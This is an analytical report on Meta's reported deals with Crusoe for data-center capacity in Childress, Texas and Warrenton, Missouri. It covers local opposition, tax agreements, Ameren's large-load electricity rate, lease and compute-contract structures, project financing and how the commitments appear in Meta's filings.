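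Developers are looking at rural Missouri mainly for its land and power. A property broker told Kukuljan that even 50 acres is very hard to find in greater St. Louis, and grids in older data-center regions such as Virginia are nearly full. Electricity also costs less in Missouri, at 12.08 cents against a national average of 16.96 cents, according to Ameren, which owns the state's largest electric utility. These are probably household prices per kilowatt-hour, so they are only a rough guide to what a data center would pay.

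### When could it open?

Under the tax agreement, Crusoe would start installing servers and processors in spring 2027, according to the Warren County Record (2026). That date now looks optimistic, because Crusoe has allowed 19 months to build its first data center at Childress, which is almost exactly the same size. At that pace, a building started right after the January 2026 approval would be finished in August 2027. But in August 2026, Data Center Map still listed Warrenton as planned. If work began in December 2026, the first building would be finished around July 2028, though some equipment could go in earlier.

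Cleanview's tracker lists a 2029 date for the second building only and gives no source for it. The date is plausible if Crusoe finishes the first building in 2028 and the second a year later. Meta could start using one building while Crusoe was still working on the other, so part of the campus could open earlier.

### What residents asked

The dispute began before the city had a plan to vote on. In summer 2025 Änna Farrar, who ran a daycare in Warren County, was researching possible new power lines near her family's home. She worried that noise and vibration would affect her sister, who has autism. Through this research she learned of a proposed data center two miles from her parents' house, KBIA reported.

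At the aldermen's public meeting that August, Farrar asked who would develop and run the data center, which land was under contract, how the computers would be cooled and how much water they would need. She also asked whether the project or other electricity customers would pay for its substation work. Another resident, Angie Krekler, relies on a private well and feared that large industrial users would draw down the groundwater. These details come from Citizen Portal's *Residents press board for information on proposed data center* (2025), an AI-written summary that carries a disclaimer about possible mistakes, but KBIA's account of the meeting is similar.

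City Administrator Brandy Walters replied that no developer had formally submitted a site plan to the city and that, as far as she knew, the matter was outside the city's jurisdiction. Staff referred residents to the county administrator and a regional planning committee, and said that some of the electrical work, at a substation called Root Beer, was in the county's territory. Farrar told the aldermen she was afraid the public would hear about the project only when it was "a done deal". The board approved the site plan five months later.

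The city's answer may have been accurate in August. A developer can secure land and study the power supply long before it applies for permission, and cities sometimes annex farmland for a project. Nearby Foristell approved a plan to annex 216 acres for another data center. But the answer left residents with nobody to question during the months when the project was being planned.

Crusoe is the developer, and Data Center Map also lists it as the operator, which answers some of Farrar's questions. Water use is less certain, but it should be low if Crusoe uses the same closed-loop cooling it plans for Childress.

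Meta's largest data center, in Altoona, Iowa, has more than twice the floor space planned at Warrenton and offers some evidence about noise and water. Chad Quick, Altoona's economic development director, told Kukuljan that the city had received no noise complaints and that the data center uses a lot of water, but less than a local pasta plant. Altoona is an imperfect comparison because parts of the campus are a decade old, and new AI equipment uses far more power per rack.

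Farrar lost an election for alderman on 7 April 2026. Opponents had more success in Festus, south of St. Louis, where four new council members took office that month after campaigning against a data center planned there. Residents' groups have also sued over the Festus project and over Amazon's campus in Montgomery County. KBIA's June report describes both lawsuits but mentions none over Warrenton. Farrar has since joined a statewide campaign for more local benefits, stronger protections and more openness from developers.

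### The tax agreement

The aldermen approved the tax agreement by four votes to two, with Christine Wait and Roger Romaker voting against. Before the vote, they briefly questioned a Crusoe representative and Mark Grimm of Gilmore & Bell, who had prepared the documents.

The agreement uses a Missouri law known as Chapter 100. Under this law, a city issues bonds, takes legal ownership of a company's equipment and leases it back. City property is exempt from property tax, so the company makes agreed payments instead. The company often buys the bonds itself, and the city does not normally have to repay them from its own funds.

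Crusoe would get a 75% reduction in personal property tax, which in this case falls on the computers, not the land or buildings. Crusoe expects to transfer the equipment to the city before 1 January 2028. If it transfers it during 2028, it must pay that year's tax in full, and the reduction starts in 2029. With billions of dollars of equipment involved, even a short delay past the new year could be expensive.

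The city's cost-benefit analysis estimates $8.366 billion for the first set of equipment and another $8.25 billion every six years for replacements. The initial amount is probably too little to fill both buildings with accelerators. If only the higher of Lancium's two Texas cost figures includes chips, the equipment costs about $26.7 million per megawatt. At that price, $8.366 billion would equip about 313 MW, close to the 336 MW IT load of one of Crusoe's Abilene buildings for Microsoft. The analysis may therefore cover only one Warrenton building, or the customer may be supplying some of the chips separately.

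The newspaper's figure of $85 billion in bonds is harder to explain. The first set of equipment and nine rounds of replacements, spread over 54 years, would cost about $82.6 billion. The city may have set a very high limit, or the newspaper may have misprinted $8.5 billion as $85 billion. The smaller figure would be close to the cost of the first set.

The tax agreement is also modest evidence that Crusoe will own the chips and that Meta is buying computing, not just leasing a building. The agreement is with Crusoe and covers servers and processors, which would make sense if Crusoe were buying them. But a developer can negotiate a tax agreement that its tenant later uses.

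On 1 December 2026, officials in Callaway County, Missouri, approved a tax break for a separate Crusoe proposal there, according to *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (Higgins, 2026).

### Does Ameren Missouri serve the site?

Ameren Missouri is the most likely supplier. It is the main utility in this part of the state, and Farrar named it when she asked who would pay for the substation work. But electric cooperatives also serve parts of Warren County, and state regulators do not set the cooperatives' rates.

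It is even less clear whether Crusoe has a supply agreement. S&P Global (2025) reports that Ameren had signed construction agreements for about 3 GW of new demand by late 2025, but does not name the customers. A construction agreement covers the work needed to connect a site, and the customer must still sign an electric service agreement before it can buy power. So even if Warrenton is part of the 3 GW, Crusoe may not yet have a contract for electricity.

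### The rate for very large users

If Ameren Missouri does serve the campus, a special rate will apply. It covers customers with a monthly peak demand of at least 75 MW, over twice the usage of Ameren's largest customer in 2024, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2025). The Missouri Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, announced its approval of the rate in *PSC Approves Ameren Missouri Large Load Power Rate Plan with Customer Protections* (2025). The rate took effect on 4 January 2026 under the commission's *Order Approving Tariff Revision* (2025).

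Like the new Texas rules, the rate is meant to protect other customers from stranded infrastructure costs by putting more of the risk on the data center.

A large customer must sign up for at least 12 years and give 36 months' notice if it does not want the contract to renew. According to Ameren Missouri (2026), the customer pays the full cost of its grid connection upfront, provides collateral equal to two years of minimum bills, and pays a monthly demand charge based on at least 80% of the maximum power in its contract.

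The customer at a 450 MW building would therefore pay for at least 360 MW of demand, even if the computers were idle. The demand charge covers the capacity the utility keeps available. The customer pays separately for energy, so the bill for an idle building would still be much smaller than for a busy one.

A customer that leaves early must pay an exit fee. According to an Ameren Missouri slide, the fee equals the minimum monthly bills for the rest of the contract or for five years, whichever is less. Under a 12-year contract, a data center that left after four years would owe five years of minimum bills instead of the remaining eight, and one that left after ten years would owe two.

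### Does the rate protect other customers?

Ameren Missouri (2025) argues that the rate makes data centers pay their fair share of grid and energy costs. A 2025 state law, SB4, requires rates that keep other customers from paying "unjust or unreasonable costs" of serving large users. The upfront payments and collateral protect Ameren if a project fails before it has bought much electricity.

The range of groups that signed the settlement is better evidence than Ameren's own statements. The signers include the commission's staff, the Sierra Club, Google and a group representing industrial electricity users. Google would have to pay the rate, while the industrial users could face higher bills if the rate didn't cover the cost of serving data centers. Neither Crusoe nor Meta signed.

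The Office of Public Counsel, which represents utility customers, neither supported the settlement nor objected to it. The Consumers Council of Missouri asked the Missouri Public Service Commission to reconsider its approval, but the commission denied the request, according to its *Order Denying Application for Rehearing* (2025).

The commission called the settlement "unanimous" in its press release, but the *Stipulation and Agreement* describes it as "Non-Unanimous". The difference is probably due to Missouri's rules, which allow the commission to treat a partial settlement as unanimous if no other party objects in time. The press release therefore does not show that every consumer group supported the rate.

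During the case, the commission also heard a proposal for stricter terms.

| Term | Approved rate | Stricter proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the rate applies | 75 MW | 40 MW |
| Minimum contract | 12 years | 20 years, including up to 5 years to reach full load |
| Minimum demand charge | 80% of contracted maximum | 90% of contracted maximum |
| Minimum for a 450 MW building | 360 MW | 405 MW |

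The lower size threshold would not affect Warrenton, which is far above either limit, but the longer contract could matter a great deal. Utilities usually recover the cost of a gas power station over several decades, so a data center could complete its 12-year contract and leave while other customers were still paying for a plant built partly to serve it. Another large user might replace the data center, but Ameren can't count on that so far ahead.

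The proposal also called for a separate customer class for very large users and a study of what it costs to serve them. Regulators use such studies to divide a utility's costs among its customers. Without a separate class, data centers' costs could be mixed with those of other large businesses, making it harder to check whether data centers were covering their share and whether customers were getting the protection promised in SB4.

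The Sierra Club supported the rate but criticised how utilities are meeting the new demand. *Missouri Regulators Approve Consumer Protection Plan for Ameren Customers* (2025) says that utilities such as Ameren are mostly building gas plants and keeping coal plants open longer. Large customers can pay extra to support renewable energy, battery storage or nuclear power, but this is optional.

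## Who owns and pays for what in a deal like this?

Meta's deals with Crusoe could take one of two main forms. In a build-to-suit lease, Meta would rent data centers that Crusoe builds to its requirements, and would install its own chips. In a compute contract, Crusoe would own the chips too and sell Meta the use of them. Neither company has published the terms, but the Childress deal looks more like a lease, while the evidence on Warrenton is mixed. By a rough estimate, 1.6 GW would cost Meta $2.2–3.5 billion a year in rent, or $10–14 billion if the price also covered chips and electricity.

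### The two forms of contract

In a build-to-suit lease, the developer finds a site, arranges the power supply and builds a data center for one tenant. The developer or its investors own the building. The tenant buys the accelerators and decides what to run on them. These leases are long because the owner needs many years of rent to recover the cost of such a specialised building. Amazon's lease on a Cipher Digital data center in West Texas runs for 15 years, according to *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026).

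The tenant normally pays for electricity on top of the rent, either to the utility or through the landlord. At Abilene, some of the power seems to come through the developer. Crusoe's local law firm, Husch Blackwell, advised the company on the rules for selling "private access energy" to the data center's tenants.

In a compute contract, the provider buys the chips, runs them and pays the power bill, and its price covers all of these costs. It may not own the building, though. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, had signed $38.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers and offices, according to a filing on edgar.tools. Those leases run for 5 to 17 years, but the customer contracts behind one of CoreWeave's recent loans average about three years, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center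 Hub, 2026).

If the chips go unused, a tenant with a lease bears the whole loss, because it has already paid for the chips and still owes rent. A customer with a compute contract usually also has to pay for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it, but only until the contract ends. The provider then has to find another customer for chips that are several years old. CoreWeave's loan lasts about five years, so it will need new or renewed contracts to cover roughly the last two years.

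Some contracts split this risk. Meta may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years from one provider, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its first-quarter accounts. The amount falls if the provider can sell the capacity to other customers.

| | Build-to-suit lease | Compute contract |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | The developer or its investors | The provider, or a landlord it rents from |
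| Owner of the chips | The tenant | The provider |
| Electricity | The tenant pays, on top of rent | The provider pays and includes it in the price |
| Usual length | 15 to 20 years | About 3 to 5 years, sometimes longer |
| Loss if chips go unused | The tenant's | The customer's during the contract, the provider's afterwards |
| Loss if the building becomes outdated | The tenant's until the lease ends | The provider's or its landlord's, once the contract ends |

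A long lease also commits the tenant before anyone knows what future chips will need. BTW Media notes that a building suited to one generation of hardware may need expensive changes for the next. Warrenton's tax analysis assumes new equipment every six years, so a building there would have to house three successive sets over a 15-year lease.

At Warrenton, the electricity contract could matter as much as the chips. If Ameren Missouri's large-load rate applies, someone must commit to buying power for at least 12 years. Crusoe could pass that obligation to Meta for the full 12 years under a 15-year lease. But if Meta signed a five-year compute contract and did not renew it, Crusoe could be left with seven years of minimum bills or an exit fee.

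### How did Crusoe pay for Abilene?

The first 1.2 GW at Abilene shows how a fairly small developer can build a very expensive campus. Investors and banks put up most of the money because a large company had already agreed to rent all of that capacity.

In October 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture, a company with several owners, for the first two buildings. Its partners were Blue Owl, an investment manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data center investment firm. Crusoe called the deal a "fully funded forward takeout", which generally means that investors commit to finance and take over a project before it is finished. Crusoe kept the job of designing, building and operating the data center.

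JPMorgan then arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). If the loan was part of the $3.4 billion, as seems likely, lenders supplied about two thirds of the money and the partners supplied the rest as equity, which takes the first losses if the project fails.

In May 2025, the partners added six more buildings, bringing the venture to about $15 billion (Crusoe, 2025). Sacra, which researches private companies, reports a second loan of $7.1 billion for this phase. It estimates that the campus has $9.6 billion in total debt and $5 billion in equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl. The debt figure is plausible because the two known loans add up to $9.4 billion. The lenders' share is again about two thirds.

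A separate property company owns the buildings, according to TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (2025). This structure usually keeps the project apart from the developer's other business, so if Crusoe got into trouble elsewhere, the property company would still have its buildings and rent.

A single "Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant" has leased the whole campus, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025). The tenant is almost certainly Oracle. Sacra says the lease runs for 15 years and that Oracle began delivering Nvidia racks to the site in June 2025. The tenant therefore supplies the chips, as expected in a build-to-suit lease.

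Banks typically pay out a construction loan in stages as work progresses. The tenant starts paying rent once it can use the building, and the owner then often replaces the construction loan with longer-term debt. Repaying $9.6 billion over a 15-year lease at 6.25% interest, the yield on Cipher's bonds, would take about $1.0 billion a year, which the owners could hardly raise without a tenant.

Crusoe's announcement of the Childress campus names no investors or lenders. Baxtel says Crusoe does not own the first building there. The owner could be a property company like the one in Abilene, rather than Lancium.

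### Why do lenders care about the tenant?

A half-empty data center in rural Texas would be hard to sell for what it cost. Lenders therefore expect to get their money back from rent, and care most about whether the tenant can keep paying it for 15 years.

A financially strong tenant can help a weaker developer borrow at a lower rate. Cipher Digital's $810 million of bonds are rated junk, which means rating agencies see a significant risk of default. But with Amazon's lease backing the project, Cipher expected to pay only about 6.25% interest.

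Loans for chips follow a similar pattern. CoreWeave borrowed at about 7% with the backing of a Meta contract, while the power and data-center developer Fermi paid 12.3% to 16.9% on loans secured by turbines and other equipment, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). On a $10 billion loan, that gap would add $530–990 million a year in interest. The comparison is rough because the two companies borrowed against different kinds of equipment.

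Creditworthy customers also help providers borrow a larger share of the cost. CoreWeave said its next investment-grade loan would cover more than 90% of the spending it financed (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). That appears to be a loan of about $4.5 billion tied to another Meta contract. By contrast, a CoreWeave loan that relies on the company's own guarantee covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs.

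A lease from Meta does not always satisfy lenders. CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer lenders big concessions in September 2026, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. A tenant generally owes no rent until it receives the building, so lenders depend on the developer to finish it. Compute contracts carry the same risk for lenders. In the contracts CoreWeave has filed, the customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing.

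Meta can reduce lenders' risk further by giving a guarantee. It did this for its Louisiana campus, where a joint venture borrowed $26 billion to build and own the data center that Meta will use. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. It is unknown whether Meta has offered a guarantee for either Crusoe site.

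### What might 1.6 GW cost per year?

The cost of similar projects gives a rough idea of what Meta might pay. The estimate here is the amount the owner would have to charge to recover its costs and earn a return of 7% to 10% a year. It assumes that 1.6 GW is facility power, which at a PUE of 1.25 leaves 1,280 MW for the computers.

1. **Buildings.** The whole Abilene campus cost about $12.5 million per megawatt ($15 billion ÷ 1,200 MW), and its first phase $16.5 million ($3.4 billion ÷ 206 MW). At those rates, 1.6 GW would cost $20–26 billion.
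2. **Rent.** Recovering that sum over a 15-year lease would take $2.2–3.5 billion a year.
3. **Chips and other equipment.** Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Microsoft's 672 MW at Abilene at $25.5 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt of IT load. Lancium's slides imply $40 million per megawatt of facility power. If both figures include buildings and chips, 1.6 GW would cost $49–64 billion in all. Taking away the buildings leaves $29–38 billion for equipment.
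4. **Use of the chips.** Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so the estimate recovers their cost over five years, at $7.0–9.9 billion a year.
5. **Electricity.** At an assumed 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, 14 TWh would cost $0.7–1.0 billion.

| | Cost per year for 1.6 GW | Cost per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lease: rent only | $2.2–3.5 billion | $1.4–2.2 billion |
| Compute contract: buildings, chips and electricity | $9.9–14.4 billion | $6.2–9.0 billion |

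Under a lease, Meta would still have to buy the chips and electricity itself, so the lease is not four times cheaper. Leasing might save Meta some money overall, since Meta can probably borrow more cheaply than Crusoe and would not pay Crusoe a profit on the chips. The estimate for a compute contract is probably too low, because it leaves out staff and repairs, and a provider may want a higher return for the risk of owning chips that quickly become outdated.

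Cipher's bonds are a partial check on the building costs. Its $810 million of debt for a 100 MW lease is $8.1 million per megawatt. If debt covers two thirds of the cost, as at Abilene, the full cost is about $12 million per megawatt.

The results depend a good deal on how long the assets last. If the buildings kept half their value after 15 years, the rent could fall to $1.8–3.1 billion. If the chips stayed useful for six years, the lifespan used in Warrenton's tax analysis, the compute contract would cost about $1.0–1.3 billion less per year.

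If Bloomberg's 1.6 GW is IT load instead, every figure for the whole deal rises by a quarter. Rent would be $2.7–4.3 billion a year and a compute contract $12–18 billion.

### Which form did Meta choose?

Crusoe's description of Childress suggests a build-to-suit lease. Crusoe says the data center will be "purpose-built" for one hyperscaler and will "support the deployment" of accelerators, so another company may supply them. Crusoe used similar language in 2024 for the first buildings at Abilene, which it called "build-to-suit". Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips at Crusoe's newer Abilene campus, so that campus probably works the same way.

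The cost of the chips also makes a lease more likely. To equip both sites itself, Crusoe would need to raise $29–38 billion, roughly four times the $8.5 billion that CoreWeave borrowed against its earlier Meta contracts. Sacra reports that Crusoe expected revenue of only about $500 million in 2025. Crusoe might still raise the money with a Meta contract, perhaps in stages, but renting out buildings would be far easier.

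The main evidence for a compute contract is Bloomberg's wording. Its story uses the loose term "computing capacity", but also "AI computing power", which would be an odd way to describe renting a building. However, Bloomberg's sources may not have specified who owns the chips. At Warrenton, the tax agreement on servers and processors adds weak evidence for a compute contract.

Meta may also have signed a different kind of contract for each site. A lease at Childress and a compute contract at Warrenton would fit the evidence reasonably well, and Bloomberg's sources could still have described the two together as computing capacity.

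### How would the deals appear in Meta's accounts?

When Meta signs a lease on an unfinished data center, it reports the future payments in a note to its accounts rather than on its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. The note includes them in a total for leases that have "not yet commenced". The total is undiscounted, so a dollar of rent due in 2040 counts the same as a dollar due next year.

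The lease begins when the owner makes the building available to Meta. Meta then records a liability for the rent and a matching asset for its right to use the building. The liability is smaller than the figure in the note because accountants discount later payments. For example, a 15-year lease at $2.5 billion a year would add $37.5 billion to the note when Meta signed the lease. At a discount rate of 5%, it would add a liability of about $26 billion to the balance sheet when the lease began.

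How Meta then records the cost depends on the type of lease. With an operating lease, Meta generally spreads the cost evenly over the term. A finance lease is closer to buying the building with a loan, and Meta records interest and the asset's loss of value separately. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) includes principal repayments on finance leases in its capital expenditure. A lease that begins in 2028 therefore adds nothing to that figure in 2026.

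Meta would normally report a compute contract in the same note, as a non-cancelable purchase commitment, and record the cost as it used the computing. But if the contract gives Meta control over particular machines, part of it can count as a lease under accounting rules, even if both companies call it a cloud service.

### Do Meta's filings show the Crusoe deals?

Both kinds of commitment rose sharply in the months around the Bloomberg report. OpenCapital gives the lease totals for 2025, Meta's note gives the figures for March 2026, and BTW Media gives those for June. *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (InternetUA, 2026) gives the lease total for September, and *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) gives the purchase commitments for that month.

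| End of quarter | Leases not yet commenced | Rise since previous row | Non-cancelable commitments | Rise since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $58.1 billion | | | |
| March 2026 | $182.9 billion | $124.7 billion | $237.7 billion | |
| June 2026 | $279.0 billion | $96.1 billion | $349.3 billion | $111.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $355.7 billion | $76.7 billion | $454.5 billion | $105.2 billion |

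Meta's filings do not show whether the Crusoe deals are leases or compute contracts, because the rise in either category from March to June was large enough to include them. At the rents estimated above, 15-year leases on 1.6 GW would total $33–52 billion, about a third to a half of the rise in leases. A five-year compute contract would total $49–72 billion, or 44% to 64% of the rise in purchase commitments.

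They also don't show that the Crusoe deals caused either rise, because Meta gives no breakdown by supplier or site and was signing with several other providers at the time. The lease total had already more than tripled between September 2025 and March 2026. If Meta signed with Crusoe before the end of March, the deals would be part of that earlier increase.

Some leases that Meta signed in July 2026 match Childress more closely. They total about $68 billion, begin in 2027 and 2028, and run for 18 to 20 years, according to BTW Media. Crusoe announced the Childress campus the same month and is due to finish the first building there in February 2028. The leases would cost Meta $3.4 to $3.8 billion a year, enough to rent about 1.6 to 2.8 GW at the estimated rates.

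The match has two weaknesses. Bloomberg reported in June that Meta was already under contract, so a lease signed in July would have to be a later, final version of the deal. Cleanview also does not expect the second Warrenton building until 2029, which is too late for this group of leases.

Meta's purchase commitments due in 2027 rose from $81.65 billion in June to about $121.4 billion by September. The June figure comes from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, and the September figure comes from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a machine-written summary whose June figure agrees with Arkolith's. The Crusoe sites can account for little of the increase unless Meta is paying well in advance, since neither is likely to do much computing before 2028.

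Meta's actual payments could be higher than the totals in its filings. For contracts with variable prices, Meta reports only the minimum it can determine, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026). Electricity at Childress could be one such variable cost if Meta pays for what it uses.

Meta's leases will go on its balance sheet only when they begin. Its operating lease liabilities were $25.15 billion at the end of 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy, while leases that had not yet begun in September 2026 totaled 14 times as much before discounting. If Meta has leased Childress, that site's share of the total should start to appear on the balance sheet around 2028, as Crusoe hands over each building.

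## Why does Meta rent capacity when it builds its own?

Meta rents because its own construction can't supply all the computing it wants, and because a developer brings land, a grid connection and money that Meta would otherwise have to find. This is largely Meta's own explanation, and it is convincing for contracts that deliver computing in 2026 or 2027. It is less convincing for the Crusoe sites, because neither is likely to provide much computing before 2028. Those deals look more like a way to reserve power for later years, before Meta knows how much computing it will need.

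### What is Meta building itself?

Meta has announced at least five campuses of 1 GW or more, the largest of which is Hyperion in Louisiana. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to build $14B El Paso data center campus with BlackRock* (2026) lists the other four, and Sweezy's *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center Into A $50 Billion Megaproject* (2026) gives the start dates for Hyperion and Alberta.

| Campus | Planned capacity | Announced budget | Timing |
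|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | More than 5 GW | More than $50 billion | Work began in December 2024 |
| El Paso, Texas | 1 GW | $14 billion | Under construction, due online in 2028 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 1 GW | About $10 billion | Announced since mid-2024 |
| Indiana | 1 GW | About $10 billion | Announced since mid-2024 |
| Alberta, Canada | 1 GW | About $10 billion | Work began in July 2026 |

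Together these campuses would provide about 9 GW, so Crusoe's 1.6 GW would add roughly 18%. This comparison excludes Meta's older data centers (the Alberta site is its 33rd) and the capacity it rents elsewhere.

Hyperion's budget grew from about $10 billion when work began to $27 billion in October 2025 and more than $50 billion by July 2026. A campus of that size also needs its own power system. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* that the local utility, Entergy, will build ten power plants for it, install 1.5 GW of solar generation and storage, and add more than 100 miles of transmission lines.

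Hyperion's budget works out at about $10 million per megawatt, the same as in Ohio, Indiana and Alberta. El Paso costs $14 million per megawatt, and SiliconANGLE speculates that Meta may be using a more advanced design there. At the El Paso rate, buildings for 1.6 GW would cost about $22 billion, within the $20–26 billion estimated from Crusoe's Abilene campus.

The chips cost far more than the buildings. Bloomberg puts the full price of Hyperion at $250 billion, including processors and some related items, according to Deutscher. That leaves about $200 billion for equipment, or $40 million per megawatt. At the same rate, equipping the Crusoe sites would cost $64 billion, around twice the estimate based on Abilene. The lower estimate isn't necessarily wrong, because Bloomberg's total may reflect more expensive future chips or include replacements.

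### Who owns the campuses that Meta builds?

Meta owns a fifth of the El Paso campus and a fifth of Hyperion as financed in 2025. It started both projects, then agreed to sell the other 80% of each to an investment firm and rent the campus back. The investor at El Paso is BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and at Hyperion it is Blue Owl, which also helped finance Abilene.

In El Paso, the shares follow from what each company contributes. Meta is to contribute $2.3 billion of physical assets, including facilities already under construction. BlackRock is to invest $4.9 billion and pay Meta $1 billion, which leaves Meta with a net $1.3 billion in the venture. That is roughly a fifth of the total from both owners, which is $6.2 billion if the $1 billion comes out of BlackRock's investment (21%) or $7.2 billion if BlackRock pays it separately (18%). The remaining $7–8 billion of the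 $14 billion budget has to come from loans or later contributions.

At Hyperion, Blue Owl contributed $7 billion in cash and the joint venture borrowed most of the rest by selling bonds. *Meta’s $27 billion bet* (Goldman, 2025) describes the sale as the largest private debt offering ever. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds. S&P rated them A+ because Meta backs the project, but they still yielded 6.58%, which is closer to what junk bonds pay. Cipher Digital, whose bonds are rated junk, expected to pay about 6.25% in 2026 with a lease from Amazon. Interest rates may have changed between the two sales, but Meta evidently paid a lot for this arrangement. At 6.58%, the interest on $26 billion is $1.7 billion a year.

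In return, Meta could build the campus without putting the full $27 billion of debt on its own balance sheet. Sean McDevitt, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, compared the arrangement to a mortgage, which lets a buyer afford a larger house than cash would. His firm advised Meta on the deal, so he is not neutral. Global Data Center Hub, which Goldman also quotes, compares such ventures to the optical fiber that telecom companies laid in the 1990s, much of which sat unused while the debts remained.

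Meta rents its newest campuses as well as Crusoe's, but the arrangements differ in how the work is divided and how long Meta commits. At El Paso, Meta develops the site and has a four-year lease that it can renew four times. If each renewal is also for four years, Meta could leave after four years or stay for 20. A developer like Crusoe would find it hard to borrow against a four-year lease from a single tenant, and would normally want 15 years or more. BlackRock may have asked for some other protection, such as the guarantee that Meta gave lenders in Louisiana.

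### How do the Crusoe deals compare with Meta's other contracts?

The Crusoe deals are large but not exceptional among Meta's purchases of capacity from outside companies. The table's Crusoe values are the estimates from the previous section, and the others come from press reports and Meta's filings.

| Provider | What Meta gets | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | AI computing | $27 billion | Signed by June 2026 |
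| CoreWeave | AI computing | $21 billion | Signed by June 2026 |
| One unnamed provider | Cloud capacity over five years | Up to $14.7 billion, less if the provider sells to others | In Meta's accounts at the end of September 2026 |
| Crusoe | About 1.6 GW at two sites | $33–52 billion as a 15-year lease, or $49–72 billion as a five-year compute contract | Reported in June 2026 |
| Several or one, unnamed | Leases of 18 to 20 years, mainly on data centers | $68 billion | Signed in July 2026 |
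| CleanSpark | A data center under development | Unknown | Seeking loans in September 2026 |

Some of these rows may overlap. The unnamed cloud provider could be Nebius, since $14.7 billion would fit within its $27 billion, and the July leases could include Childress. The list is also incomplete. CoreWeave, for instance, has borrowed against more than one Meta contract, so Meta may have agreed to pay it more than $21 billion.

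The dollar values of the Nebius and CoreWeave contracts can be roughly converted to gigawatts. By the earlier estimate, a compute contract costs $6.2–9.0 billion per gigawatt per year. The two contracts' combined $48 billion would therefore buy 1.1 to 1.5 GW if both run for five years, and less if they run longer. Crusoe's two sites, at 1.6 GW, would exceed that total.

The Crusoe deals would make up only 4% to 9% of Meta's future commitments, which came to about $825 billion at the end of September 2026. That total seems to combine leases that have not begun, non-cancelable contracts and the flexible cloud agreement. Not all of the money is for AI, because the non-cancelable contracts also cover energy and, according to InternetUA, consumer hardware for Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality and glasses division.

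Meta signed most of the summer's new leases in July. The total rose by only about $9 billion in August and September, though some older leases may have begun in those months and dropped out of it. Meta's other contracts grew faster than its leases in the same quarter.

Other leading technology companies also rent capacity. In July, companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had more than $850 billion of data-center leases that had not yet begun, according to 金融界's *Meta未来数据中心租赁承诺增至2790亿美元 环比增长53%* (2026). Meta's $279 billion at the end of June was about a third of that. Meta competes with these companies for the same developers and sites, which is a reason to sign early.

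### Does a shortage of computing explain the deals?

Meta has said since 2025 that it needs more computing capacity than it can build. That October, Meta (2025) told investors that its needs had grown faster than it had expected three months earlier. It planned to meet them by building its own capacity and contracting with cloud providers.

The fullest account of Meta's reasons is its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held six weeks after the Crusoe report. Susan Li, the finance chief, said Meta was short of supply and expected to remain so for the foreseeable future, even in its core business. (Li said "demand constrained", which the published transcript corrects to "supply".) Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing for much more than Meta had paid for it.

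Those offers are good evidence of a shortage if Zuckerberg described them accurately, because buyers rarely pay a premium for something they can easily get elsewhere. However, he did not name the buyers or the prices. Meta's own spending also suggests a shortage. Its infrastructure costs rose partly because of spending on other companies' clouds, and it listed payments for third-party AI tokens as another reason its expenses had grown.

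But a shortage in July 2026 can't by itself explain why Meta would rent capacity in Childress, because Crusoe had not started construction there when Bloomberg reported the deals and is not due to finish the first building until 2028. Li said Meta's current plans aim to get as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027, and that capacity available soon is generally worth more than capacity available later. By that standard, the Crusoe deals are a second priority for Meta.

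The Crusoe deals make sense as a response to a shortage of computing capacity only if Meta expects the shortage to last. Li expects capacity across the industry to stay tight, but acknowledged that usage beyond 2027 is harder to predict. The contracts with Nebius and CoreWeave fit the immediate shortage better, provided those companies have chips running or nearly ready.

### Is renting faster than building?

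Renting from Crusoe does not appear to get Meta capacity sooner than building its own. Meta's El Paso site is due online in 2028, the same year as the first building at Crusoe's Childress site, and already had facilities under construction in July 2026.

Renting could still be faster for Meta than building another campus itself. Lancium had already been preparing the Childress site for more than a year. If Meta had looked for its own Texas site in June 2026, it would probably have needed a new grid connection just as the state was changing its rules, and could have waited more than a year for ERCOT's transmission plan. A site further along in that process could therefore matter more to Meta than Crusoe's construction skill.

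This argument depends on Childress having approval for its full 1.0 GW, which is not certain. It is weaker for Warrenton, whose electricity supplier is unknown. Crusoe's main contribution there may be the land and the city's approval.

Using several developers also lets Meta build in more places at once. Each campus needs its own engineers, electricians and negotiations with a utility, and Meta's staff can manage only a limited number of campuses. Meta has not given this as a reason, but it would help explain why a company that builds 5 GW campuses also uses developers.

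### How much flexibility does Meta gain?

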